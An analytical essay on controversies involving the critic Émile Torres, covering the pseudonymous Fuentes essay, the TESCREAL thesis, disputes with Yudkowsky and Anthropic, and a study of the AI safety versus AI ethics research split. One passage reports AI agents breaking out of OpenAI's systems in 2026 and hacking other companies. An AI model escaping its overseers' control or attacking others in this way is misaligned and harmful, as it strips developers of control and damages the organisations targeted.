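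One Forum reader agreed with Halstead that the Bulletin owed his side an apology, but thought that parts of his letter exaggerated, because the magazine had at least added a note correcting the charge. Halstead replied that if the magazine thought his side was lying about the consultations it should say so, and if not it should remove the charge. An editor who has heard both sides and cannot tell which is right may reasonably print both. Everyone agrees that the fifth credit was wrong, but Halstead had a point about the other four, since his letter offered evidence that those consultations took place. A dated email would settle most of the question. Without one, readers have the word of MacAskill's team against Torres's report of what the researchers said. Both could be sincere if some of the five had forgotten a brief exchange or did not consider it a consultation.

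Peter Watson, another scientist named in the acknowledgements, said on Twitter that Torres had never contacted him, although the article says Torres wrote to all of the scientists named there. An email may have gone astray, but if Watson was right, Torres had overstated their own consultation in an article that accused MacAskill of the same thing. Another researcher from the acknowledgements wrote that MacAskill's team had made it quite clear that the text was a chapter of the book, and thought MacAskill had represented the field well. This researcher had ignored Torres's request for comment because it was only about the crop sentence and "smelled like a 'gotcha'".

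But MacAskill's team had asked this researcher about emissions scenarios, and the researcher admitted having no expertise on crops. MacAskill warns readers that his advisers don't necessarily agree with him and that the errors are his own. Still, a list of 30 scientists looks reassuring, and readers can't tell from it whether anyone who knew about maize had checked the sentence about crops.

### The "Mark Fuentes" essay

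On 8 November 2022, two weeks before the Bulletin article, someone using the name Mark Fuentes published an essay on Substack accusing Torres of dishonesty, harassment and the use of fake accounts. Fuentes claimed to be a New York public defender with slight ties to effective altruism, and to be using a pseudonym for fear of becoming Torres's next target. Much of the essay covers the disputes over quotations, the CSER profile, "Democratising Risk" and Giving What We Can. Torres calls the essay libellous and denies harassing anyone.

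Fuentes also revealed that Torres had posted on the EA Forum as "Alex Williams". In September 2022, during the argument over Cremer and Kemp's paper, Torres used this account to defend their own memory of events in the first person, apparently because they had forgotten to switch accounts. In a second comment, Torres complained that an anonymous user was spreading falsehoods about them. Torres soon deleted both comments and, from their own account, asked the moderators whether the community was happy for people to attack others anonymously.

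Torres has since admitted using a pseudonym there, and gives the same reason as Fuentes: "I, too, am afraid of being harassed by people". Torres doesn't pose as an independent supporter in either of the September comments. The account's earlier comments look worse, because in them "Alex Williams" asked, as if puzzled, why anyone took seriously Bostrom's argument that we may live in a computer simulation. Hours earlier, Torres had tweeted under their own name that the argument was flawed.

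The dates do not support Fuentes's claim that Torres created the account to evade the one-year ban from the Forum. The ban ended on 12 May 2022. Fuentes places the simulation comments a few hours after a tweet of 24 May, and the other comments date from September. Torres could have opened the account before the ban ended, but Fuentes does not say when it was opened.

Torres replied at length in June 2024, mostly about who wrote the essay. They left the accusations themselves for a separate article, which they doubted was necessary. They did object that Fuentes had quoted drafts that Torres had put online for comment and then chosen not to publish. They also denied turning on effective altruism because it had rejected them, writing that the Future of Humanity Institute had invited them to speak in 2017 and paid for their housing, and that CSER had hosted them in 2019.

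Most of the reply concerns threats. Torres reports that an anonymous account messaged them on 11 October 2022, warning that "an EA superhero will break your kneecaps", and that a newly created Twitter account posted the same warning the next day. The following week, Torres received an email calling them a "psycho" and another threatening to publish personal information. Other accounts appeared, posted about Torres obsessively and then went silent. In June 2023, an anonymous emailer mentioned a murder-suicide and hoped that something less extreme would make Torres change. Torres reported the email to the police in Germany, where they were living. They had already asked the Centre for Effective Altruism for help and had come to believe that it was unwilling to act.

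In November 2022 Torres tweeted that the Fuentes account had been "stalking, harassing, lying about, impersonating, and threatening" them. Fuentes called this a complete fabrication, condemned threats of any kind, and denied ever having contacted Torres. The threats may well be real, whoever sent them, and one Forum member who criticised Torres's behaviour found Torres's account of the threats plausible. But the published evidence connecting them to Fuentes is mainly their timing. Torres's reply emphasises an email that arrived within hours of Fuentes opening Twitter and Substack accounts on 20 October 2022. Elsewhere the same reply gives the date as 30 October, which would remove the coincidence. The first date fits the rest of the timeline better, but the discrepancy matters because the argument depends on close timing.

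Torres attributes the essay to a particular effective altruist, but also says they want to lay out the facts without making specific accusations. Torres's evidence is circumstantial. Identical screenshots appear in several places, including an earlier pseudonymous article that disappeared at about the time Fuentes published. Accounts were created within minutes or days of one another, and their users repeated the same complaints in similar words. Torres also cites what acquaintances told them about the person's hostility.

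All of this could point to one author, or to several people who disliked Torres, read the same threads and shared files, with Torres picking the coincidences out of two years of online activity. Torres showed the person a draft in confidence, and the person replied that it was false but declined to identify a false statement. Fuentes did not respond. Nobody has established who wrote the essay.

Torres dates their "first critique of longtermism" to 19 October 2021, the day the Aeon essay appeared, but the Current Affairs essay had come out almost three months earlier, and Forum members had been quarrelling over the mini-book since March. The later date makes the hostility look more like a reaction to Torres's 2022 magazine articles, although the personal quarrel began well before them.

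### Whether to answer Torres

An anonymous user reposted the essay on the EA Forum on 1 May 2024, and Fuentes reappeared to defend it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long active in the movement, had at first found the essay helpful and thought it was written in good faith. He now thought Fuentes was misrepresenting their identity, and probably had a substantial history in effective altruism and perhaps a grudge against Torres. He based this partly on Fuentes's tone and partly on patterns Torres had described, which he called suggestive but by no means conclusive. He also thought readers should not give anonymous accounts the benefit of the doubt, because doing so would let people claim whatever identity best suited their argument.

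Cotton-Barratt asked Fuentes to confirm the story privately. Young and another Forum member offered to act as go-betweens, but Fuentes refused because any disclosure carried a risk. A member called Jason suggested a confidentiality agreement and a check of an identity card and bar number, which a practising lawyer could surely have arranged.

Fuentes's screenshots of the "Alex Williams" comments give some support to Cotton-Barratt's view. They were taken two and five minutes after the comments were posted, so whoever took them was following the thread closely, weeks before Fuentes's accounts existed. A newcomer could have got the screenshots from someone else, but nothing in the essay suggests this. They are decent evidence that the author was not an outsider, but much weaker evidence of who the author was.

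Fuentes answered that identity has no bearing on whether the claims are true. That is right for quotations and public posts. Young admitted he had not looked very hard for errors, but he had found none. Andreas Kirsch, an Oxford doctoral student with no ties to the movement, had checked the essay in early 2023 and judged it "substantially true". The complaints about Greaves and Häggström hold up when checked against the originals. But accurate examples can still give an unfair picture, and Young thought the author had selected the evidence very adversarially. Readers will be less alert to that selection if they believe a disinterested stranger compiled the evidence.

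Many Forum members had stopped caring about the details and wanted to know whether they should pay attention to Torres at all. In the most prominent reply to Halstead's 2022 letter, a member thanked him for writing it but wished it were not on the Forum, because attacks like Torres's took up time and emotional energy for little reward. In 2024 another member hoped that everyone could "collectively agree to make Émile irrelevant". Others pointed out that the movement could not do this while newspapers kept quoting Torres. Torres (2026) still calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*.

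Jason proposed a compromise. He argued that people waste their time debunking a crank whom nobody believes, but should answer even poor criticism when it has enough reach to do damage. If a critic has a poor record of quoting accurately, people responding could limit themselves to work that a reputable publication had vetted, so they wouldn't have to check every tweet. This would not have helped with the Bulletin, a reputable magazine that checked the charge with MacAskill's team, because the team was still furious with the result.

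David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises the movement, wrote that many of the complaints about Torres might be true, but that Torres might still raise important concerns. He feared that dislike of Torres had made people less willing to hear criticism of racism from anyone. One person replied that engaging with Torres was like engaging with Donald Trump, because a sufficiently hostile critic has nothing useful to offer. Thorstad said that he too ignored people who behaved badly, but tried to separate the person from the concern.

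He is right about that, because a false statement about MacAskill's advisers does not make MacAskill's claim about crops any stronger. Thorstad had put off writing up his own concerns about racism because he expected effective altruists to react badly. Several members urged him to write them up and promised him a fair hearing. Another warned that Thorstad had spent years building good relations with effective altruists, and that an unknown critic should not expect the same welcome.

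## The TESCREAL argument and the split between AI safety and AI ethics, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, Torres increasingly aimed their criticism at the people building artificial intelligence. This drew Torres into an existing disagreement between two groups of researchers who both want to limit the harm AI does.

AI safety is work on preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe or escaping human control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces its technical agenda to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The 2016 paper covers how to stop a system from causing side effects, gaming the measure that rewards it, doing damage while it explores, or failing in unfamiliar conditions. It also covers how people can supervise work they cannot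 fully check.

AI ethics is work on harms from AI such as bias, labour exploitation, surveillance and concentrated power. In a well-known 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers can see different problems in the same failure. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, a safety researcher may conclude that its designers gave it the wrong objective. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose past decisions it learned from, who chose the objective, and whether an employer should use such a program at all. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, while safety researchers and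 engineers complain that calls for "justice" are often too vague to build into a system.

### Gebru and Torres's argument

Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one bundle. Extropians and cosmists hope that humanity will settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence fairly soon. In April 2024 Gebru and Torres set out the argument in a paper in the journal First Monday. DAIR introduced the paper on a web page, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, by asking how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at almost any mental task, became a dominant goal in AI.

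Part of their answer is that these movements share members and a history. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association before he wrote about existential risk, and Yudkowsky argued with extropians on their mailing list before he founded LessWrong. Torres followed a similar path. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres recalls being horrified around 2006 by *The Singularity Is Near*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book about accelerating technology. Torres gradually accepted Kurzweil's view that nothing could stop this process, and later worked as a research assistant on the book's sequel, but now rejects that view.

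Gebru and Torres also argue that the values behind much of the work on AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. There is a real historical connection through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But Gebru and Torres go further, claiming that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They also claim that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" helps the developers avoid accountability.

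In "The TESCREAL Bundle", Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks and develop safety procedures for each. This advice doesn't depend on the paper's historical argument. An engineer can test a translation program on translations, but it is much harder to define an adequate test for a machine meant to do everything. AI safety researchers worry about the same difficulty.

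### Whether the bundle holds together

Much of the criticism concerns the grouping itself. In a 2023 essay, James Hughes, a left-wing sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh called the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory and complained that it lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Ozy Brennan made a friendlier version of this objection in Asterisk. Gebru and Torres's list includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects an artificial general intelligence to wipe out humanity, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI have blood on their hands.

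Brennan admits that the concept is useful, because the two men share assumptions that outsiders may miss, including the beliefs that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these ideas as accepting the rest, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

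Torres answers that people who disagree fiercely can still belong to the same movement, and Torres has called the quarrel between effective altruists and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, a "family dispute". The phrase fairly describes people who disagree about how to reach the same future. It also allows for the possibility that Yudkowsky helped to start a race he now wants to stop, since his warnings about superintelligence may have attracted people who wanted to build it. But such influence would not be a reason to think that he supports the race or opposes stopping it.

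Torres's definition has also broadened. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) says TESCREAL is best understood as "a name for the dominant, orthodox worldview within Silicon Valley". On this definition, saying that TESCREALism dominates Silicon Valley is close to saying that the dominant view is dominant. To show that these ideas drive the AI race, Torres needs to identify them independently and then show that they influenced what companies did. Torres attempts this by claiming that every major company in the race "directly emerged" from the movement and that the companies pursued a techno-utopian vision before they pursued profit. This may be largely right about the origins of some laboratories, but "every" is too strong, because Meta was running a social network and selling advertisements long before it began pursuing superintelligence.

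The eugenics argument has a different weakness, because an idea can have a terrible history and still be true. Gebru and Torres would answer that they are describing attitudes that survive today. In that case, the evidence has to come from today's researchers and their systems rather than from Huxley's career.

*We Can Totally Just Unplug It, and Also We Should* (2026), from the AAUP-NC Critical AI Policy Project's blog on AI policy in North Carolina, handles this more carefully. It calls general intelligence, the single capacity that IQ tests supposedly measure, an unrigorous fiction that survives largely because of the eugenics movement. It explicitly does not accuse Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, of holding straightforwardly eugenicist beliefs, but it criticizes him for relying on a bad concept. But a machine could be dangerous because it is good at many things, whether or not a single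 capacity explains them all.

### From "safety" to "pro-extinctionism"

Torres has since made a more serious charge, that the ultimate aims of AI safety, as traditionally conceived, are "broadly pro-extinctionist" (Torres 2026, in *AI Safety, Explained*). In Torres's account, Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as anything that prevents a posthuman utopia, and safety researchers want to "align" superintelligence so that it does not cause one. An aligned superintelligence would therefore bring about the utopia, and Torres expects ordinary humans to die out once posthumans exist.

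The first step is a reasonable reading of Bostrom, but not of Ord, who left humanity to decide what its potential is for. The argument also has little bearing on researchers who use "alignment" in its ordinary technical sense, meaning that an AI system does what people intend. They can try to stop a program from earning reward in unintended ways without having any opinion about posthumans.

The last step is a prediction that many of the people Torres criticises would reject. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who expect humans and posthumans to coexist from people who want posthumans to replace us. Torres argues that the first group is deluded, because posthumans would see us as useless and in the way. Torres may be right, but a person who wrongly expects coexistence does not favour extinction. Torres nevertheless lists Amodei and OpenAI's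 chief executive, Sam Altman, as pro-extinctionists, while granting that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out.

Torres wrote this essay in response to an article by Olle Häggström, whose words Torres had truncated in 2021. The article was about "AI successionists", people who would hand the world to machines even if humanity went extinct. Torres complains that focusing on this group hides the TESCREALists who want to become the machines themselves.

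Some people in technology do have strange ideas about replacing humanity. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) opens with the investor Peter Thiel hesitating when a New York Times columnist asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel eventually said yes. His hesitation is odd enough to report, but it is weak evidence about anyone else's views.

### Two arguments with Yudkowsky

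In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, Yudkowsky called for an international halt to large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by an airstrike on a rogue data centre. He accepted some risk of nuclear war to enforce the halt, but did not propose a nuclear attack. Torres criticised him for the proposal and saw it as evidence that TESCREALists are cavalier about nuclear war.

Brennan replied in Asterisk that governments have made such calculations since 1945. Helping Ukraine, for example, might increase the chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon, but NATO countries helped anyway. The comparison is imperfect, because Russia's invasion was visible to everyone, while Yudkowsky would risk war to prevent a catastrophe whose likelihood experts dispute. If he is right about that likelihood, the risk could be worth taking, so the argument depends mostly on how dangerous AI is.

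Brennan also pointed out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and asked how anyone would enforce it without the threat of force. A country that ignored Torres's moratorium would raise the same problem as one that ignored Yudkowsky's treaty. Sanctions or control of the chip supply might work for a while, but someone who rules out military action has to accept that a determined government might continue the research anyway.

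Brennan is less fair about Torres's wider views. Brennan accuses Torres of "a complete rejection of technological progress" and describes what would happen to premature babies without modern medicine. But in the line Brennan quotes, Torres calls on humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan deals mainly with the second option. The accusation also doesn't fit Torres's paper with Gebru, which recommends building AI for defined tasks. Brennan does allow that Torres may have put things more strongly than they meant. The alarm has some basis, though, because Torres called for an end to economic growth in another article.

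The second argument followed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares warn that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Torres's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025) begins with Yudkowsky's old predictions. According to Torres, Yudkowsky expected in 1996 that the singularity would arrive in 2021, then moved the date to 2025. Torres writes that Yudkowsky also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, and thought his own team would build a superintelligence by about then.

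Yudkowsky's record on dates is poor, which matters when deciding how much to trust his forecasts. His organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is now vaguer about timing. In *The Problem* (2024), it did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but said it would be only "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. It was much firmer about the outcome, predicting "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds such a system this decade. Yudkowsky's bad dates don't show that he is wrong about this, since a real danger can arrive later than predicted.

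According to the subheading of Torres's essay, the two authors "hide their radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern about safety. But Yudkowsky has written openly about wanting a "glorious transhumanist future", a phrase Torres quotes elsewhere. His transhumanism is a good reason to ask what he would do with a superintelligence he trusted, but it doesn't mean he is pretending to fear one he doesn't trust.

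On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year on LessWrong. They listed AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's systems in May 2026 and began hacking other companies in July. These incidents support the claim that companies struggle to control their systems, which many people doubted when Yudkowsky first made it, but they are not direct evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

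### Anthropic and effective altruism

In December 2025 Torres published "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why". The word "cult" is hard to reconcile with how often effective altruists argue with one another in public. Forum members, for example, had urged Thorstad to write up his concerns about racism. Torres criticized the movement again in a September 2026 essay, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Torres calls the company "basically an EA organization", on the grounds that Amodei was one of the first effective altruists, and expects the sale to bring the movement billions of dollars.

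Anthropic, by contrast, says its purpose is to develop advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. Daniela Amodei, its president, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

That makes Anthropic sound more distant from effective altruism than it has been. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whose remark about climate change opened Torres's 2021 essay, led the company's first large investment round. A New York Times profile in November 2026 discussed Dario Amodei's involvement in effective altruism and rationalism, and Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's influence on him. "Founded and funded partly by people close to effective altruism" would be accurate. "Basically an EA organization" suggests that the movement runs the company or that its staff share one philosophy,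 and a shared history doesn't establish either. How much money reaches EA charities will depend on how much the shareholders give and to whom.

Torres headed their discussion of the profile "NYT: Dario Amodei Is a TESCREAList", but the newspaper reported only his interests and associations, and the label appears to be Torres's own. Torres had also overstated Amodei's claims in an article published a week earlier. According to Torres, Amodei writes that superintelligence "will enable us to radically modify our biology" and upload our minds within three to eight years. This omits the hedges in the passage Torres had quoted from the same essay in October, where Amodei says "there is a chance" of gaining the power to modify human biology and that uploaded minds "might someday" help humanity transcend its physical limits. Even with those hedges, these are extraordinary things for the head of a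 large company to contemplate.

### What Torres fears from AI

Torres nonetheless takes AI risk seriously. In 2022 they argued in the Washington Post that AI could accidentally cause human extinction. *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* (Torres, 2026) describes the beginning of a "potentially catastrophic" wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Torres thinks that superintelligence might kill us by accident if it is badly controlled, or leave us to be replaced if it is well controlled, either of which is a reason to stop building it.

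This puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky on policy than to many critics of AI companies. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, argues in *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (2026) that generative AI is harming people today and that there is no need to waste time on "science fictional scenarios". Torres also criticizes Silicon Valley but spends a good deal of time on such scenarios.

Journalists often find it easier to present two sides. In September 2026 the news outlet Zeteo commissioned essays "from each side of this contentious issue". Soares (2026) argued in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that the threat was real and urgent, and Marx presented the sceptical view the next day. Torres could not have argued for either side without dropping something they believe.

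Torres may soon have more influence of their own. In *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) reports talks with about 15 academics and activists about founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute". After the November midterm elections, they wrote that young progressives entering Congress might listen to the institute. If it campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, it will share that goal with Yudkowsky's institute, which it will also be teaching legislators to distrust.

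### Measuring the split

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how divided the two research communities are, which these quarrels can't show, by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 about safety or ethics. About 45 per cent of these used only safety keywords, 46 per cent used only ethics keywords, and under 10 per cent used both. Their map of collaborations includes only the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of the 6,442 papers.

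Their headline result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one side. The figure is 73.5 per cent for collaborations involving safety specialists and 68.2 per cent for those involving ethics specialists. These three figures are consistent only if the count leaves out the large group of authors who work on both. For every 100 collaborations between two safety specialists, the 73.5 per cent figure implies about 36 that cross the divide, and the 68.2 per cent figure then implies about 77 between two ethics specialists. That makes 177 of 213 collaborations within a side, which gives the reported 83.1 per cent.

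Those authors make up 51 per cent of the network. Pairing them at random would keep only about half of their collaborations within a side, so the result shows that specialists mostly work with others on their own side. It doesn't show that four-fifths of all collaborations in these fields stay on one side, and half of the regular authors have already used terms from both.

The chains of co-authors linking AI safety and AI ethics depend heavily on a few people, but mostly because a few prolific researchers connect any large network. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the two fields, and the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The lengths of the chains are a clearer sign of separation. A chain of five steps or fewer connects 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs, against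 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels.

The gap is real but modest, and co-authorship can't show whether researchers dislike each other, because they tend to write with colleagues who know the same methods and attend the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the arguments about distraction and vagueness led to the separation, but they did not test this.

Blaming Torres for the split would be harder still. The agenda-setting safety paper dates from 2016 and the Buolamwini and Gebru study from 2018, when Torres was still part of the existential risk community. Separate conferences and funders were already keeping many of these researchers apart. Torres's articles may have made readers more suspicious of the other camp, but the study of six years of papers combines them all, so it can't show whether the distance grew after Gebru and Torres published their paper. For now, the quarrels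 help describe the split but are weaker evidence of its cause.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument about distraction in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout.

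The result counts against the idea that the public can worry about only one AI risk at a time. It is weaker evidence about competition for research money, because a foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing extinction can't spend the same million on auditing hiring software.
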